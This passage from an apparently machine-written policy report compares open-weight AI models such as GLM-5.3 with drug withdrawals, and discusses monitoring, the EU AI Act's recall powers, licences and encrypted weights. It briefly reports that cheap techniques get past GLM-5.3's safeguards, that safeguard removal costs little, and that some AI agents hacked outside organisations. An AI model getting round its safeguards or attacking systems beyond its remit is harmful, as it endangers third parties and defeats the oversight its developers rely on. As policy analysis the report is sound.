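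According to Vonk, Anthropic took those zeros as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The second test is rather small to support that conclusion, because by the rule of three, a model that fails all 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 3%, which is close to 4%. A third exercise is more persuasive. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

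Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. But GLM-5.3's weights are public, so others could check the results for that model. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

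"At least once" is a generous standard, so readers need to know how many tries a model had. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Differences in set-up can affect results just as much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes a joint US and UK test in July on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, the benchmark that Anthropic used for its browser test. Kimi K3, an open model, never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes out of 41, or about half. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts. It would be unwise to compare the two sets of figures directly, because the models, the scoring and the number of tries may all have differed.

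### Why old weights need new tests

A test result depends on the model's weights and on the tools, instructions and computing budget that the tester gave it, which improve over time even though the weights don't change. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Someone who later builds better software around GLM-5.2 may get more out of the same weights than AISI did.

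Falling prices have a similar effect because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. If each run had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁷¹, or about 76%, but a tester who tried V4-Pro only five times would probably record none. Real runs may fail for the same reason every time, and repetition would then help much less.

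Further training can change a model's capabilities more abruptly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the shorter phase that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled. The July assessments of GLM-5.2 were accurate about the model as released, but within weeks they were out of date as estimates of what its base model could be trained to do.

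Few people could repeat what Z.ai did, since it had its own data, staff and computers. Removing safeguards is much cheaper. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues point out that only one capable team has to do the work, because it can then publish the result for ordinary users to download.

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever there is a material change in training methods, tool use or the way they release a model. Measure 7.6 of the EU Code similarly requires a company to update its risk report on a model if something has seriously undermined its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and serious incidents with a similar model. Companies must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, but only for their most capable models,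 and only if a model's abilities or circumstances have changed. That schedule suits closed models, which companies tend to retire. For an open model, the six-monthly duty lapses once its developer releases something better, even though the older model may still have many users.

Repeated tests track what a model can do, not the harm it has done. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied quick and visible damage. But a month is short, and we would also expect no public attributions if a few groups were using the model carefully.

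### What the EU Code expects of monitoring

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring. Signatories must gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects, and use it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. If they also run products built on their own model, they must monitor it there. The Code then lists methods that they must take into account but needn't all adopt. An open-weight developer can carry out many of them:

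| Method in Measure 3.5 | Possible for copies that other people run? |
|---|---|
| Feedback from users | Only what users volunteer |
| Anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties | Yes, if people know about them |
| Community tests and public leaderboards | Yes, since anyone can run the file |
| Talks with affected groups | Yes |
| Watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes, for whatever is public |
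| Support for independent research | Yes, and more easily than with a closed model |
| Private logging of inputs and outputs, with watermarks or metadata | Logging no; watermarks sometimes survive |
| Information on breaches of the terms of use | Only breaches that come to light |

The list also includes monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning, but the Code gives this as an example for models whose weights nobody can download.

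Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide access, so an open-weight developer may have met much of this requirement on the day of release. A developer that publishes only the safeguarded version still has to provide access to the one with the fewest safeguards, though evaluators can often remove the safeguards themselves.

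An open-weight developer could therefore comply with Measure 3.5 in good faith and still have no idea how many people use its model. Most of the methods that work either collect reports of harm or test the weights. Logging is the only one that would measure use, and it doesn't cover copies run outside the developer's own service.

### Indirect signals

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai proposed ways for developers to learn how their open models are misused when they have no usage logs, in the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues. The most interesting is to study abuse of comparable closed models. If the provider of a closed model finds customers using it to write convincing invoices for fraud, people are probably doing the same with open models of similar ability. The developer of an open model can then test its model for this use.

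Misuse data from closed providers is more useful for identifying the kinds of misuse that open weights might see than for estimating how common each kind is. Suppose a closed provider finds that 2% of the accounts it bans were making malware and 60% were sending spam. The proportions among users of downloaded weights could be quite different, because spammers may not care much about being banned, while malware authors may move to private copies to avoid attention. Misuse that the closed model reliably refuses might also hardly appear in the provider's figures. A developer that sells access to its own open model has a closer comparison because the weights are the same, but its customers have still agreed to let somebody else see their requests.

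Tse and colleagues also suggest monitoring derivatives on public platforms, and sharing early warnings and incident responses between organisations. A developer could then run its standard tests on any derivative that becomes popular, and would learn fairly quickly if one had gained a dangerous ability or lost its safeguards. Shared warnings would help in cases like the malware one, where the developer might otherwise hear nothing. Tse and colleagues accept that these measures don't restore the visibility a developer gives up on release. The measures can still help a developer decide what to look for and where to start when it next tests an old model.

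## What drug withdrawals are and what they have achieved

A drug's maker or regulator may end its supply when a new warning is not enough to deal with its harms. Sometimes they also try to recover what patients already have at home.

### Ways of taking a drug away

A company can withdraw a drug by ceasing to sell it, often before a regulator demands any action. A regulator can suspend the drug's licence while it investigates a problem, or revoke it permanently, and either step makes further sales illegal. A less severe option is to restrict the drug to certain patients, as happened in the United States in 2000 with the heartburn drug cisapride. These measures affect only future supply. Retrieving tablets already distributed requires a recall, which may also cover just one faulty batch of a drug that otherwise stays on sale.

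American rules use "recall" and "withdrawal" more narrowly. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law badly enough for the FDA to take legal action, such as seizing it. Correction can mean relabelling the product or destroying it where it is. A "market withdrawal" is a removal for a minor violation or for no violation, as in routine stock rotation. Doctors and researchers use "withdrawal" for any end to a drug's supply for safety reasons.

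A firm can start a recall at any time, and the FDA can request one. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* lists the products whose recall the agency can order. These include medical devices, biological products, infant formula and food, but not most ordinary drugs. The agency can still go to court over those drugs, but according to the manual, recalls are generally quicker, especially when a product has been widely distributed. A recall needs a firm able to carry it out, so if the maker has gone out of business, the FDA may have to warn the public or contact the buyers itself.

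### How far a recall reaches

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger of the product:

| Class | Danger from using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

A recall also has a depth, the level of the supply chain it must reach. A wholesale-level recall collects stock from warehouses, a retail-level recall also collects it from pharmacies, and a consumer-level recall asks patients to return what they have bought. Under the FDA's rules, which FindLaw reproduces, the depth depends on the danger and on how widely the product has spread. Planners must also consider how easily people can identify the product, whether they could notice the fault themselves, how much remains unused, and whether patients would run short of something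 essential.

The firm then usually checks that its customers received the notice and acted on it. At the strictest level of checking, it contacts all of them, and at lower levels it may contact 10%, 2% or none. These checks are possible because drug companies and wholesalers keep records of whom they supply. Patients are harder to reach, and the rules reserve public warnings for urgent cases where other ways of stopping people from using the product seem inadequate.

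### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began promoting thalidomide in 1957 as a remarkably safe sedative, and the drug soon reached more than 46 countries. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride and the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz separately linked thalidomide to birth defects. McBride had seen malformations in about 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug, compared with a usual rate of 1.5%, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. Estimates of the number of affected babies worldwide range from about 10,000 to more than 24,000.

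Grünenthal and its British distributor, the Distillers Company, stopped selling thalidomide at the end of 1961. The British health minister, Enoch Powell, told Parliament that Distillers had acted within a week of hearing from abroad about possible birth defects (Hansard, 1962). The MP who had questioned him put the delay at 18 months, counting from the first reports of harm in the medical press. Those early reports probably concerned nerve damage in the patients themselves, so both men could be right about the dates, but they disagreed about which harm should have prompted the withdrawal.

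Other countries took longer to withdraw thalidomide. Canadian sales continued until March 1962, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* adds that some pharmacies still had the drug after that. New Zealand banned it in August 1962. The historian Susanne Klausen recounts that inspectors recovered more than 2,500 tablets from chemists' shops in the Otago district alone.

Tablets in people's homes were harder to deal with. In a British parliamentary debate in June 1962, James Dance described a constituent who had thalidomide left over from treatment for poor sleep (Hansard, 1962). She took it on three nights while pregnant, and her baby had severe malformations. Dance gave no dates, so she may have taken the tablets before the withdrawal. But he also read out a letter from a woman who still had a supply in May 1962 and would have used it in another pregnancy. She had heard that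 the makers withdrew the drug only because long use caused slight nerve trouble.

The makers had told doctors about the withdrawal, but the government's chief medical officer did not ask doctors to warn women with leftover tablets until 17 May 1962, more than five months later. The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society* points out that this letter named only the brand Distaval, though Distillers had also sold thalidomide as Asmaval, Tensival, Valgis and Valgraine. The accompanying press warning called the risk "slight" to avoid alarming expectant mothers. Even a frank warning would have missed some people with the drug at home, because containers of prescribed drugs often didn't name their contents, as an MP complained in Hansard (1963).

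The United States had never approved thalidomide, but doctors there had received supplies for trials. At a news conference transcribed by the JFK Library (1962), President Kennedy said that nearly 200 FDA staff were working on recovering the drug, and urged women to check their medicine cabinets. According to *Honour For Doctor Who Banned Drug*, a newspaper report from the time held by Papers Past, inspectors had interviewed 1,073 of the 1,231 doctors on the list and found that 87 still had some thalidomide. Although the list of recipients was complete and all of them were professionals with an address, inspectors had yet to trace the other 158, about one in eight.

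The disaster also led governments to set up the reporting systems described earlier. In 1963 the World Health Assembly called for countries to share news of adverse effects quickly, and in 1968 ten countries founded the WHO's drug monitoring programme. It had 165 members by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

Thalidomide itself later returned to use as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy. In trials, it improved the skin lesions of at least 70% of patients, against about 25% on placebo. The FDA (1998) approved it for this use under unusually strict conditions. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, only to registered patients, and for a month at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting, and regular tests during treatment.

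*Thalidomide use in the US* reviews the programme's first six years, during which about 124,000 patients registered. About 6,000 of them were women who could become pregnant. One was pregnant while taking the drug and miscarried. Two others turned out to have been pregnant before they received any. The count includes only reported pregnancies, but three among 6,000 is still a very good result for a drug this dangerous to a foetus.

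Brazil has had more trouble controlling thalidomide, and pregnant women there have continued to take it. The country uses far more of the drug for leprosy, and its health ministry bought almost 104 million tablets between 1998 and 2018. Brazilian law also requires registered prescribers, contraception and pregnancy tests. But de Jesus, Santana and Leite (2020) found in *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* that the ministry had never built the national patient register the law demands, and that some health centres dispensed the drug without accreditation.

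### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the gut, and rofecoxib was meant to be gentler. Bombardier and colleagues (2000, *New England Journal of Medicine*) tested this in the VIGOR trial, giving 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or a high dose of rofecoxib for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib group had about half as many ulcers and other gut events, but 0.4% had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

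Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, much as aspirin does. But naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks to account for the result, far more than aspirin does. In 2002 the FDA added the finding to rofecoxib's label, and doctors went on prescribing the drug widely.

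Merck ran a trial to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, giving 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other serious clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo (15 versus 7.8 events per 1,000 patient-years). Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

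Many people had taken rofecoxib by the time it was withdrawn. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They combined the drug's extra risk with how much people used it. Nobody could identify the individual patients harmed, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and one caused by rofecoxib looks like any other. It took randomised trials to detect the link, whereas two alert doctors could spot thalidomide's because the limb defects it caused were so unusual.

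Jüni and colleagues (2004) argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier. They pooled trial results in the order they became available. The trials available by the end of 2000 covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk of heart attack was 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib as with the comparison treatments (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). They found little sign that the result depended on whether rofecoxib was compared with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo.

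Merck could cite an earlier analysis of 23 trials by Konstam and colleagues (2001), some of whom worked for the company. They found more heart attacks, strokes and related deaths only in the comparison with naproxen. A large share of the heart attacks in Jüni and colleagues' early total also came from VIGOR, so their pooled result was less independent of that trial than it may appear. The evidence in 2000 probably didn't settle the case for withdrawal, but it did justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. Merck never completed such a trial. The answer came instead from its research on bowel polyps, and might otherwise have taken longer.

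### The record of 462 withdrawals

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every medicine that companies or regulators had withdrawn for this reason between 1950 and 2014. They searched WHO lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and the medical literature. After excluding herbal and over-the-counter products, withdrawals for commercial reasons and a few others, they had 462 medicines. For each, they recorded the best evidence of harm available before the first country withdrew it:

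| Best evidence before withdrawal | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomised follow-up studies | 43 | 9% |
| Mainly case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning from mechanisms, mostly animal studies | 56 | 12% |

Regulators and companies have mostly withdrawn drugs on the basis of case reports, which are accounts of individual patients, so rofecoxib is unusual in having evidence from large trials. Case reports have been the main evidence less often for newer drugs. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but for only 9 of the 26 (35%) launched from 2000 to 2008.

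The median delay between the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Over the decades, first reports have tended to appear sooner after launch, but withdrawals have not consistently followed those reports any faster. Some of that delay is unavoidable. The reviewers knew which drugs had proved harmful and could search backwards for the earliest hint, but a regulator who sees a single case report can't know whether it is the start of a pattern. The suspected reaction may never be confirmed, as the 56 published signals that Loke and colleagues followed up suggest.

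Of the 462 medicines, 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. African countries withdrew significantly fewer than countries on other continents, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to weaker regulators. These figures probably exaggerate how much countries disagree, because the reviewers didn't know where each drug had been on sale, and a country can't withdraw a drug that was never sold there. But countries do disagree about some drugs. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that some governments had withdrawn while others still listed them as essential.

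A study of withdrawn drugs can't show how often regulators withdraw one. Downing and colleagues, whose results appear in Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), started from approvals instead. They took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, a median of 11.7 years. About a third had at least one new safety action in that time, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval. There were 123 actions in all:

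| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label | 61 |
| Safety communication to doctors and the public | 59 |
| Withdrawal | 3 |

Withdrawals made up about 2% of the actions and affected just over 1% of the drugs. For every drug withdrawn, doctors received about 40 new warnings about drugs they could still prescribe.

### Supplements that came back

Pieter Cohen of Harvard and his colleagues bought and analysed 27 dietary supplements, on average 34 months after the FDA had recalled them. The products were among 274 recalled because they secretly contained prescription drugs, anabolic steroids or other banned ingredients. Eighteen of the 27 still contained a banned drug, and 17 contained the same one the FDA had found, according to Long (2014), *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements*. The rate was highest among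 products for athletes, where 11 of 13 still contained a banned drug.

HealthDay's *Recalled Supplements Linger on U.S. Store Shelves* (2014) gave the wrong impression of this result by saying that two-thirds of recalled supplements had stayed on sale. The two-thirds refers only to the 27 that the researchers tested. At least 18 of all 274 recalled supplements, or about 7%, remained both on sale and adulterated. The Council for Responsible Nutrition is the industry's main trade association, and its *CRN Decries JAMA for Exaggerating Extent of Findings in New Study* (2014) also complained of exaggeration, but agreed that any adulterated product still on sale exposed weak enforcement.

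After nearly three years, these bottles are unlikely to have been forgotten stock. *Dangerous dietary supplements return to store shelves* (2014) attributes the problem to a few companies that repeatedly sell contaminated products. A recall can remove bottles from shops, but a company can make more of the same mixture, and supplements in the United States don't need FDA approval before they go on sale.

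### Deciding whether to withdraw

Every effective drug harms somebody, so evidence of harm is not enough to justify a withdrawal. A regulator has to compare the drug with whatever patients would take in its place. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, the drug prevents *b* serious events that would happen on the best alternative, and causes *r* that would not. If each event it causes is *w* times as bad as each one it prevents, the drug is the better choice for those patients only if

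*b* > *w* × *r*.

In VIGOR, severe gut complications such as heavy bleeding occurred at a rate of 6 per 1,000 patient-years on rofecoxib and 14 on naproxen, so *b* was 8. Heart attacks, strokes and other serious clotting events occurred at a rate of about 17 on rofecoxib and 7 on naproxen, so *r* was 10. Rofecoxib would have been the better choice only for someone who thought a heart attack or stroke was less than 0.8 times as bad as a severe gut complication, and few people would think that.

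The answer varies between patients. Someone with three times the usual risk of gut complications and an ordinary risk of clots would have a gut complication rate of 42 on naproxen and 18 on rofecoxib. Their *b* would be 24, and they might reasonably prefer rofecoxib even if a stroke seemed twice as bad as a bleed. The answer also depends on the alternatives. If the same person took naproxen with a stomach-protecting drug that prevented half of the gut complications, the rate on naproxen would fall to 21. Their *b* would then be only 3, and the case for rofecoxib would mostly disappear. For this reason, regulators often wait for a better alternative before withdrawing a drug. The diabetes drug troglitazone left the American market in 2000, once doctors had two similar drugs that were safer for the liver.

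Restricting a drug makes sense if the patients who benefit are easy to identify and the regulator can control who gets it. The American thalidomide programme restricted access successfully. Without that control, the regulator may have to choose between leaving the drug available to people it will injure and taking it away from people it helps. In February 2005, the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

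The harm from losing a drug is also easier to overlook than the harm from taking it. A database of adverse reactions may include a patient who has a heart attack on a painkiller, but it probably won't link the withdrawal to a patient who goes back to living in pain or bleeds from an older drug. Onakpoya and colleagues list the loss of effective medicines among the drawbacks of withdrawal, along with the public's loss of confidence in medicines.

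### When withdrawal works

Rofecoxib was about as easy to withdraw as a drug can be. Merck held the patent, so when it stopped supplying the drug, no other company could lawfully take over. Patients got it by prescription from pharmacies, which could return their stock. Patients who took it daily would run out within weeks. Most also had good reason to stop, since they were taking the drug for their own health and had just learned that it might give them a heart attack.

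Thalidomide also had few makers, but people took it as a sleeping pill only when needed, so tablets could stay in a cupboard for years. The women who had them wanted to be safe, and many would have thrown the tablets away if someone had clearly told them what the tablets were. When thalidomide returned to the United States, prescriptions were limited to one month, so little of it could build up at home.

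The supplements lacked nearly all of these advantages. Small companies could make them cheaply and sell them without a prescription, and a recall didn't stop them from selling more. Some customers may not have wanted the recall to succeed, because a supplement containing a steroid could build muscle unusually fast, as they had hoped.

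## What withdrawal and recall can mean for downloaded weights

When Merck stopped supplying rofecoxib, its use ended within weeks because patients ran out of tablets. Downloaded weights don't run out, so someone with a copy of GLM-5.3 can use it for ten years and pass copies to friends. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and Thinking Machines, which publishes such models itself, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible. If they are right, it isn't obvious what a regulator could mean by withdrawing or recalling a model.

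### The irreversibility argument

The argument is that a developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can't undo the release. Every copy of a weights file is identical to the original, and nobody keeps count of the copies. Running one requires nothing from the developer, such as a password or a connection to its servers, and people can ignore a request to delete the model. Tse and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one.

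A recall needs a list of the people who have the product, and no such list exists for open weights. There are only partial counts, such as the scan that found about 175,000 Ollama hosts. Even a complete list may not be enough. American inspectors had a complete list of the doctors who had received thalidomide and still had trouble tracing them all.

Running a large model does require something, though, which is expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to Z.ai's page for the model on Hugging Face. The memory it needs depends on how many bits each weight takes up:

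| Bits per weight | Size of GLM-5.3 | 80 GB processors needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 19 |
| 8 | 753 GB | 10 |
| 4 | 377 GB | 5 |
| 2 | 188 GB | 3 |

These figures leave out the extra memory a model uses while running. Few people own ten data-centre processors, and many will find it easier to pay an inference provider than to rent the processors. The technology site Dataconomy reports that people could use the previous model, GLM-5.2, through Z.ai's own service, Cloudflare's, and more than 20 outside coding tools. These are identifiable companies, and each could stop offering the model within a day or so. Nobody seems to have published what share of the model's use goes through them.

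Compression makes hardware less of an obstacle to running the weights. By early September 2026, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, including *GLM 5.3 GGUF* from Unsloth, an outside company, which comes with instructions for running it on one's own machine. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of the original over the previous month. Many of those were probably automatic requests, but if only one in a thousand left a usable copy, about 400 people or organisations already had one.

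Tse and colleagues think that, for the largest open models, the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Those actors are also the best able to keep a copy running after a withdrawal, which makes this view less reassuring. For small models, hardware is hardly an obstacle. The image model that someone used to make sexual images of a classmate may well run on a gaming computer.

Holders of downloaded weights can ignore a developer's request to stop using them, but some may still comply. A hospital that keeps using a model it knows is defective risks a lawsuit, and its staff don't want to harm patients. A hobbyist might stop out of caution or never hear about the request. A malware author will probably ignore it. Nobody appears to have measured how many holders comply, so any figure is a guess.

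Copies also do harm only when people use them. If a withdrawal leaves 10,000 copies on disks but cuts users from a million to 50,000, most of the accidental harm will probably disappear.

The argument still shows that withdrawal can't protect against a harm that requires only one copy. A criminal group that keeps GLM-5.3 on its own machines loses nothing if every platform removes it. A developer therefore can't publish the weights and rely on withdrawing them if problems appear. It has to assume that the model will remain available permanently, including to people with better tools and cheaper computing than anyone has today. But whether a withdrawal is worth attempting depends on who is causing the harm, which the argument doesn't settle.

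### What the EU AI Act means by the words

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines both terms. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall concerns copies that people already have, and is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Drug safety has a similar distinction.

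Both definitions concern AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. In the charity's case, gpt-oss-20b is a model and the health chatbot built on it is a system. To recall the chatbot, the charity only has to switch off its server. The Act doesn't define what recalling the model would mean. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks the changes lawmakers made in 2026, shows both definitions unchanged.

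The Act nevertheless lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The inclusion of recall looks deliberate, because a recital reproduced in *Article 94*, a page on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, also lists withdrawing and recalling the model among the means of enforcement.

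The definitions for systems fit open weights rather loosely, though they are the obvious ones to apply to models. A recall need only *aim* to get copies back or disable them, so a measure could qualify even if it failed. It also concerns copies supplied to deployers, and Article 3 excludes from that term anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes. On this reading, a hobbyist's copy at home falls outside the recall.

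A provider that refuses a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the power to make these requests as the last of three escalating powers, after demands for information and evaluations of the model. The same fines apply to the first two. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

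The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, but not GLM-5.3 or gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published three days after the cut-off.

### How a provider could obey

If the Commission asked Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.3, Z.ai could delete the files from its own repositories or block downloads from the EU, and stop serving the model to European customers. It could also ask platforms and inference providers to do the same, but Article 93 applies to the model's provider, roughly whoever developed it and put it on the market under their own name. A company that only hosts GLM-5.3 probably has no duty under Article 93 to act on the Commission's request to Z.ai.

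According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compressing a model is unlikely to do that. Unsloth would then not be the provider of its compressed copies, and Z.ai would have no control over them, so the Commission probably could not order anyone to remove them under this article. For a heavily modified derivative, the Commission would have to identify the new provider and make a separate request.

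The Act also covers only supply to the EU market. If GLM-5.3 stayed on a server in Asia, someone in Paris could still download it by routing the connection through another country.

For a recall, Z.ai could publish a notice, write to its customers and business partners, and ask them to delete their copies and tell anyone they had passed the model to. It might hear back from only a few hundred companies. Z.ai could plausibly argue that it had complied, since it had taken measures aimed at ending the model's use. The Commission might reply that a measure with no prospect of ending that use doesn't count as aimed at ending it, but nobody has tested either argument.

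### Whether the Commission has used the power

The Commission appears not to have used Article 93 by early December 2026, at least publicly. Its first formal step was the milder one of requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

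On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

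This restraint fits the Commission's stated approach. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks fail. The AI Office may also lack the staff for many formal cases. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand its staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030.

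The recall threat also targeted companies whose leading models are closed. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to recall the model behind an agent, OpenAI could switch it off, much as it rolled back GPT-4o. An order to Z.ai would be a harder test of Article 93, and the Commission may not want its first recall to be one that visibly fails.

### Licences that reserve a right of recall

Some developers have tried to keep the ability to recall a model by writing it into the licence. An unusually far-reaching example is the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence of 2022, which accompanied the image model Stable Diffusion. It reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that breaks the licence, remotely if need be, and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

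The right to restrict the model remotely is of little use, because Stable Diffusion's weights are a file that people can run offline and the licensor has no way to disable or change their copies. The duty to use the latest version is more practical because it gives a law-abiding company a reason to replace a defective model, provided that the licensor has made a new version and the company hears about it.

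Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models contain a similar right to restrict misuse remotely. They also let Google terminate the agreement with a user who breaches it, who must then delete every copy, including derivatives. Meta's Llama licences have a comparable rule. But these terms allow termination only after a breach, so a user who has kept to them can carry on using a model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI gave up even more control by releasing gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which irrevocably grants permission to copy and modify the work.

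Licences are difficult to enforce even after a breach. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it. Meta would have had to discover the use, identify the users and persuade a court with jurisdiction over them to act. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that derivatives uploaded to platforms don't reliably keep the original model's licence terms.

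A developer could write a stronger clause that ended all users' right to use a model 30 days after a safety notice. Company lawyers would take that seriously, so it might get some businesses that host their own copies to stop using the model. It would do very little about deliberate misuse, since someone writing malware is already breaking more serious rules. It could also put off careful users, who may have chosen open weights so that nobody could take the model away.

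### Weights that need a key

Encryption could in principle let a developer disable a model after release. The developer would publish the weights in encrypted form. To run them, a processor would have to be verified by the developer's server as a genuine, locked-down chip. The server would then send it a key to decrypt the weights inside its protected memory. If each key lasted 30 days, the developer could recall the model by refusing to issue new ones, and every copy would stop working within a month. The American thalidomide programme similarly limited prescriptions to a month's supply.

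Tse and colleagues describe encrypted weights and keys managed on the processor as promising, but add that nobody has demonstrated them for a frontier model. A further difficulty is that the lock has to hold everywhere, because a single unscrambled copy can circulate like any other file. If 10,000 organisations have the model and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

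1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The developer would also need to stop people from copying the weights out during fine-tuning or study, which are two of the main reasons for wanting open weights. Users could no longer work offline for long. A hospital would depend on the developer's server, and a government could order the developer to switch off copies in another country. It is debatable whether weights that anyone can download but that need permission to run would still count as open.

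### Staged release

A developer can reliably withdraw a model only before its weights are public, and a staged release extends that period by starting with closed access. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a limited group, then opening monitored access to the public, and only then considering publishing the weights. It also suggests a stage in which customers fine-tune the model while the company keeps the weights, so that it can still monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service and so has an interest in recommending it, but a company does have these controls while it alone holds the weights.

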